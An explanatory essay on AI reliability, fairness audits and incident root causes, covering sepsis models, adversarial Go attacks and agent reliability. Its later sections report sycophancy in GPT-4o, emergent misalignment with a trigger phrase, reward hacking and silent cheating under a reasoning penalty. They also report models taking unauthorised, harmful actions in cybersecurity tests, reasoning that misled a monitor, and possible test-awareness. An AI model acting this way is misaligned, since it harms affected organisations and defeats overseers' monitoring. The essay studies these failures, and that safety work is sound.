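When base rates differ between groups, an audit can't show whether a risk score should have equal false positive rates or equal predictive value. A court that uses the score has to decide whether wrongly detaining someone is worse than releasing someone who reoffends, and how the burden of mistakes should be shared between groups. A framework can require the court to make these choices before it sees the results, publish them and name the person responsible. Without such a rule, the vendor can pick whichever measure its product passes and call the product fair.

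Some causes of bias are also ones that no single organisation can fix alone. When employers screen applicants with language models that make the same errors, many of them can reject the same person, and *Monocultural Biases* finds that this exclusion affects some groups more than others. Each employer might still pass an audit of its own tool, such as the one New York City's law requires. Only a regulator or researcher who could compare employers would be likely to notice the problem.

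Kusner and Loftus think an algorithm may be the wrong tool when demographics influence nearly every piece of information it could use. The health algorithm was not such a case, because measures of illness were available and much less distorted than cost. But a new target only changes who gets a place in the programme. Even if the hospital improved access to care for its own patients, the $1,801 gap would remain at every hospital that did not.

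## Whether better models are less brittle

A health algorithm with a well-chosen target can still fail when a hospital's patients, equipment or habits differ from those in the training data. Today's models are far more capable than those of a few years ago, and some of this brittleness is disappearing. But programs that play Go better than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, and the best chatbots still miscount objects in a photograph, so brittleness is probably not only a weakness of immature models.

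### Shortcuts, hidden differences and a conflict with accuracy

Before chatbots became common, researchers proposed several explanations for brittleness and tested them on smaller models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that models often learn a rule that works on the training data but is not the intended one. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes swapped positions, it still classified them by position and got them wrong. A model that reads chest X-rays could make a similar mistake by relying on signs of the portable scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients, instead of signs of disease.

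Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, the same year. Many rules may fit the training data equally well, and chance can decide which one a model learns. They trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who trained one copy and tested it on familiar cameras could not have known whether it was one of the better ones.

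In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Suppose a disease has one strong sign that points to the right diagnosis for 95 of every 100 patients, and hundreds of faint clues that together are almost always right. A model that adds up the clues can be 99% accurate, but to do so it has to follow the clues over the sign in at least four of the five cases where the sign misleads. If an attacker can shift every faint clue slightly, so that together they point to the wrong diagnosis, each of the other 95 patients looks like one of the misleading cases. The model then gets at most a fifth of them right, and its accuracy falls to 19% at best. A model that used only the strong sign would score 95% with or without the attack. In the researchers' experiments on real images, models trained to resist attacks also lost some accuracy on unaltered images.

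Shortcut learning has held up best as an explanation for brittleness in recent models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, notes that models can partly solve some existing image questions by using common language patterns or quirks in the wording rather than the picture. Underspecification probably persists too, but checking for it directly would require training the same large model many times, which is expensive. The conflict between robustness and accuracy is a weaker general explanation, because the two can improve together. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models did better on questions chosen to fool older ones.

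### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who do not, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

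Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and measured an AUC of only 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that it raised alerts in 18% of stays yet missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

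In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed this to how Epic defined sepsis, though people often describe it as a failure to transfer to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores from patients whose clinicians had acted before the alert. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't clinically meaningful.

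The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which looks like shortcut learning. An order is good evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection, so it is no use as an early warning to that doctor.

Other evidence does point to distribution shift. A later comparison of hospitals, in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Across outside evaluations, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

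Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Epic's own performance scores were 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were similar or better.

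| Health system | AUROC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a gap of 0.19 between the best and worst sites, compared with 0.10 for the new version. This is progress, but all four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study can't show how well it would perform at a new site without that adjustment.

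Large differences between hospitals remained after that adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients were in that situation. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, so a better model does not immediately help every patient.

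### Superhuman at Go and still beatable

A sepsis model is only moderately accurate, so its brittleness might just reflect a lack of skill. Go programs are a better test of whether skill brings robustness, because their average play is far above human level, the rules never change, and an opponent can attack only by making legal moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that Go has no built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness, since a good move against a tricky opponent is also good in ordinary play.

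Earlier researchers had nevertheless trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into building a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounds and captures. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn to beat KataGo with the same trick, and novices can learn to defend against it.

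KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker with 8% of the computation used for the defence, and it then won 92% of games. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture. An attacker using this trick won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions before each move, well above the 64 it needs for superhuman play.

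The researchers then ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker to beat the program and retrained the program to beat the attacker. The final program could defeat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Examining more positions helped, and the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions. But another attacker, trained for longer, won 42% even at 65,536 positions.

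Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. The original type processes the board in small patches and might struggle with large shapes, so Tseng and colleagues built a top-level Go program on a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is self-play, the practice of training a program against copies of itself. A copy with the same blind spot would not exploit it, so the program would never learn to defend against it.

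These results show that superhuman skill can coexist with a weakness that a novice could avoid, but not that the weakness is permanent. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine-round contest. The opponents in these experiments were also trained to win, whereas most patients and doctors are not trying to defeat a hospital's software. How well models handle accidental variation is a better guide for ordinary use.

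### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how well AI agents cope with such variation, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Another 26 tasks simulated an airline's customer service, where agents changed bookings and issued refunds.

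Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted each task five times. An agent that succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task has an outcome consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The researchers also checked whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money each time.

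The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The changes were rephrased instructions, renamed and rearranged data fields, and tools made to fail with a probability of 20%.

Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that rare disasters are not hidden by good results elsewhere.

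Over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the more open-ended tasks. Agents coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, but many were still sensitive to rephrased instructions, so a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" might get a different result. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. However, models did not get noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures on the open-ended tasks, and some recent ones got worse.

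Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on the consistency measures. The formula may account for some of this. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score, while a better version that succeeds four times in five gets only 0.36. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from tasks that agents used to fail every time and now sometimes complete. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised, because occasional failures are harder to plan around than constant ones.

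Faulty tests can also make a model look unreliable. Earlier researchers found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, which left 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' calibration scores, since a model that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model that fails a hard task may be unreliable or just not skilled enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions.

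The Google researchers tested 18 models in three ways. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given four attempts at each question, they got every question right at least once. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on every attempt, the five models' scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. A developer can look for what those families have in common, which would be much harder if the errors were scattered at random.

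Visual perception was behind 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), which explains part of this, but questions with images must still have produced roughly twice as many errors each as text-only questions, if not more. Extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, perhaps because a model that has misread an image mostly goes on to reason carefully from that misreading.

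Google's results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Every family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in tests in May and June 2026. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd.

Other visual tests are much harder for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking over an image repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite strong results in reasoning and coding. The test has only 85 questions, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. The models also tended to succeed on different questions, so a single average would not show which tasks each could do.

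### Small errors in long tasks

A 1% error rate per step can make a long task more likely to fail than succeed. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 97% reliability per step, the chance falls below half after 23 steps. To complete 100 steps correctly nine times in ten, an agent would need to be about 99.9% reliable on each.

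This calculation overstates the problem when errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but on the tenth it gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks rather than 37%. All its errors fall in the same tenth of tasks, and further errors in a task that has already failed don't lower the completion rate.

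An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. If it makes an error on a step with probability *e* and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With an error rate of *e* = 0.01 per step and *n* = 100 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same gain as a tenfold cut in the error rate. In mathematics, a computer can help with such repairs by checking each step of a formal proof and flagging the errors.

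Most work has no such checker. Most agents did well on the tool failures that Rabanser and colleagues introduced, but such failures generally produce an error message or a missing reply. An agent that misreads a potassium level gets no error message. To correct the mistake, it would have to suspect that something was wrong, and recent models have not become consistently better at recognising their own failures. An agent may also notice its mistake too late to undo it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Similarly, an agent that sends a patient's notes to the wrong person cannot reverse the disclosure.

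An organisation can make a long task more reliable by designing it so that errors are easy to detect and undo. The hospital's assistant could prepare a discharge letter in stages, with software comparing the drugs, doses and test results against the record after each stage. An early error would then be less likely to spread into later paragraphs. The model would be the same, but the risk of error in the checked facts would no longer accumulate with each step.

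### Shrinking in some places and moving to others

The evidence suggests that models become less brittle as they improve, but that some brittleness remains. The new sepsis model varies less between hospitals than the old one. Agents handle broken tools well, and in Google's exam the better models were more consistent. When a model had to be right every time to pass a family, the weakest of 12 representative models passed 18.6% of the families and the strongest passed 92.4%.

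Progress has been uneven, though. It seems to be fastest where developers can easily generate examples and check the answers, which they can do better for text and coding than for vision. As old weaknesses disappear, the remaining failures become harder to predict from a model's general ability. A model may miscount the mugs in a photograph, for example, when someone who has watched it solve a difficult mathematics problem would naturally assume it could count them.

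Staff may check a better model less carefully, so brittleness that has moved to an unexpected place can do more harm than a familiar weakness, even though there are fewer failures overall. Restricting where and how the assistant operates remains useful because it reduces the number of situations in which the assistant can fail unexpectedly.

### What testing before release can reveal

Repeated tests can reveal much of the accidental variation that a single run misses. A hospital could have the assistant summarise the same record five times, rephrase the request, change the order of the laboratory results, and count how often a drug or dose changed. It would not need to know what caused the changes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal use, with stricter levels for agents that act alone.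 An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but a poor choice to issue refunds unsupervised.

Testing on local data is just as important when a model comes from elsewhere. A hospital can record a new sepsis model's scores without showing them to staff, then compare the scores with patients' outcomes. This also lets the hospital choose its own alert threshold instead of copying another hospital's.

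The comparison becomes harder once staff can see the alerts. A doctor who receives one may order cultures and antibiotics, and the standard definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used relies partly on those orders. A false alert could therefore lead to a patient without sepsis being counted as having it, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the four health systems started using the new model, so this effect was probably small there.

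A test can't cover conditions its designers didn't imagine. KataGo passed every test based on the known attack and then lost to slight variations of it. A developer whose product faces hostile users should therefore pay someone to search for new attacks on the finished version, as Tseng and colleagues did, instead of replaying old ones. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't rule one out, because another team or a larger budget might find what the first search missed.

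Fixed questions also lose their value once developers have trained on them. For this reason, Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions in its exam private and has asked the public to submit new ones. A hospital could likewise withhold some of its test records from the vendor. It would need to retest the model on them after each update, because two versions of a model can have the same average score and fail on different patients.

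## Whether the causes of unsafe behaviour can be found and removed

An update can also make a model behave worse towards its users while its test results look good. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release, then explained in some detail what had gone wrong, which few developers have done so publicly for unsafe behaviour in a product.

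### A reward for pleasing people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

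A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If one change makes users' approval 20% of the total, the candid answer still scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. A second change that also adds 20 percentage points would look equally safe if OpenAI tested it separately. With both changes, approval makes up 40% of the total, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8.

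OpenAI's review before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward signal, the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to please them.

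OpenAI's first remedies did not depend on knowing the cause. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems, including deception and hallucination, block a launch. Those promises address an organisational cause, but the technical explanation is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. It still considered the thumbs-up data useful, so some pressure towards agreeable answers probably remained.

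Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's later account of the sycophancy problem to a good postmortem of a service outage. He had found little detail in the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The first explanation was consistent with the later account but gave outsiders much less to examine.

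### When a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers can establish a cause more firmly if they introduce it themselves. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, such as its wishes or its views on humans and AI, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because broad misbehaviour had emerged from narrow training.

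Two comparisons helped to identify the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the harmful version gave people code that could hurt them without telling them. In another experiment, the model learned to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared, and it then misbehaved elsewhere only when that phrase was present, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

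Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature had become much more active after the bad training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better, so the feature helped cause the misalignment. Retraining the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment back to zero.

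This is probably the clearest case of researchers finding and reversing a cause of unsafe behaviour. But they had chosen the bad examples themselves, so they knew where to look. The retraining also did not delete what the model had learned about unpleasant characters, so another batch of bad examples could presumably bring the behaviour back. Training on incorrect health advice had the same effect as training on insecure code, so a hospital that trains a model further on its own records should test it on more than medical questions.

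Retraining can also work in one setting and fail in another. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut the developer did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave more broadly, including through sabotage. Safety training on ordinary conversations can then make them behave well in conversation while they still misbehave as agents. An auditor who only chatted with such a model might wrongly conclude that the developer had removed the cause.

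### Less talk of cheating and more cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google avoids penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in this reasoning, though doing so might seem to stop the model taking one. Dragan and Popa (2026) illustrate why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, with a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

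Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

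For every 1,000 times the model cheated at the start, 112 of them silently, it would have cheated 1,260 times at the end, about 459 of them silently, if the signs in its solutions track actual cheating. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, even though a search for suspicious words suggested a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a finished product.

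The penalty was applied during training, where root causes often lie, but it only suppressed a symptom and made the remaining cheating harder to find. A framework that calls for fewer recorded signs of misbehaviour could encourage the same mistake unless auditors also check what the model did and whether its developer had penalised it for what it wrote.

### The misconfiguration and the model

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) concerns a harder case, in which nobody knew the cause in advance. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

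Anthropic's diagnosis of the incidents changed over the summer. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July, when the company regarded them as closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later retreated from.

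The misconfiguration was a cause of the incidents, which Anthropic believes would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the faulty connection only gave the models the opportunity, and does not explain what they did with it. A separate incident, in which the internet access was deliberate, supports this distinction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a similar test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

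To study how the models contributed to the four incidents, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, even when it acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. More evidence that the target was real made no difference, but the model never attacked when it was given an operator's note about authorisation. Better instructions might therefore have prevented one incident and not another, although both resulted from the same misconfiguration.

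Anthropic concluded that the models were willing to risk harm to finish a task (recklessness) and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing (biased reasoning). It also withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, because they had relied on what Claude wrote. The same reasoning misled a monitoring program, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims. Here the reasoning contained a false reassurance, whereas Google's experiment reduced the warning signs in a model's reasoning.

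### A remedy without a full explanation

Anthropic then searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It narrowed the possibilities but could not identify a single root cause, which is consistent with Richard Cook's view that accidents seldom have one.

Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end, whereas biased reasoning should have become more common if training had consistently rewarded it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. The website was in fact simulated, and design flaws made some of these tasks impossible to solve. Such episodes might have taught the model to make the same excuse elsewhere, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

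Anthropic also built training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

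A later experiment supports this judgement. The researchers took a version saved midway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the tasks help, but it does not show that their absence created the fault. The saved version already had the fault, and training can reduce a fault without revealing what caused it.

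For many purposes, a developer can fix a fault without explaining it, but if it then changes its methods, it can't tell whether the new ones will bring the fault back. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is a large part of why some of its models are more willing than others to cross boundaries. In a simulated attack scenario, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other models never did. Cheating can evidently cause this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it did so in Mythos 5.

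Both companies also released the version that people preferred to use, despite a warning. OpenAI's testers were uneasy, and Anthropic saw a slight fall in safety scores, though neither warning was strong at the time. The system-safety engineers would probably look for a cause in these decisions as well as in the training data, and ask how much evidence of danger a company needs before it gives up a more popular product.

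### Whether the repair worked

Anthropic's newer models did better in simulations based on the incidents.

| Measure (lower is safer) | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average biased-reasoning score, from 1 to 10 | about 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The failure has become rarer, but models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, so the results don't show that its cause is gone. Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That doesn't establish that they would hold back in a real system, because they might mistake it for a simulation,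 as Mythos 5 did.

A model may also behave better because it responds to signs that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or through awareness of being evaluated. Improvements from better training would carry over to real use, at least in part, whereas awareness of tests would improve the developer's measurements without changing behaviour outside them.

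### Safe because of what the models could not do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, through pursuing something their developer did not intend. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training.

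The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

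A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe can be safe whatever its faults. This is a legitimate reason to rate the risk as low, but the weakness does not fix the faults, nobody maintains it as a control, and it diminishes as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold does not measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the finding suggests that a safety argument based on what models cannot do may need frequent revision.

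### Who has to look for the cause

Incident analysis now identifies technical causes in some cases. It works best when researchers introduced the cause themselves or when a developer can compare a model with the version released just before it. For a fault that developed over months of training, even a determined developer may find only contributing conditions and a partial remedy. The tools are improving. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, intended to help developers address root causes. The team included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

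Standards and laws require less than the best investigations achieve. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for root causes only after an organisation fails to meet a requirement, and the AI Act's duty to investigate dangerous high-risk systems does not apply yet. For general-purpose models, the closest requirement is in the EU's code of practice, which experts drafted to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to include a root cause analysis when they report a serious incident. The analysis should cover the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report little more than the date of a critical incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies.

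Even the code leaves two gaps. It applies to serious incidents, so it would cover an update like GPT-4o's only if someone could link the flattery to serious harm. It also does not clearly require a developer to examine why training produced a model that would exploit a misconfiguration, so a company might satisfy it with an analysis that stopped at the misconfiguration, as Anthropic's did in July.

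A stronger rule could require developers to reproduce the failure, change the suspected cause, and test whether the behaviour changes in situations they did not use for the repair. It would also have to make them keep reward settings and the model versions saved during training. Anthropic could run its experiment on Mythos 5 only because it still had a copy from midway through training. A hospital cannot investigate this way itself, but it could make access to the findings a condition of its contract.

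## Whether frameworks change what is built and deployed

An organisation can adopt a risk management framework by writing the policies, completing the assessments and passing the audits, while its systems fail as often as before. The framework has an effect only if the organisation builds or deploys something different because of it, and its systems then fail less often. Similarly, a contract that gives a hospital access to a developer's findings helps patients only if somebody acts on them.

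Researchers know much more about whether organisations adopt frameworks than about whether frameworks change what they build and deploy. In 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told MIT Sloan Management Review that people were still trying out methods that "are not proven to be effective". The best available evidence comes from one city's welfare project, a New York hiring law, medical device recalls and AI companies' safety policies, and none of it comes from a controlled experiment.

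### Amsterdam's welfare model

Few public bodies have followed the advice on responsible AI as thoroughly as Amsterdam did when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made this choice by hand. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), applicants under investigation could be required to hand over bank records, summoned to city hall or visited at home unannounced, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applicants and do so more accurately.

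The developers had earlier Dutch scandals in mind, including the one over childcare benefits. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and the consulting firm Deloitte and Amsterdam's personal data commission approved the project. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in a public Dutch database, describes a process in which one employee would review each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide, with instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

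The city first ran the model on past applications, where a wrong flag had no consequences. The model wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, published these figures for the first version:

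| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures and better on the third, the same kind of conflict that Chouldechova found in COMPAS. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure on the first measure from 17.7% to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

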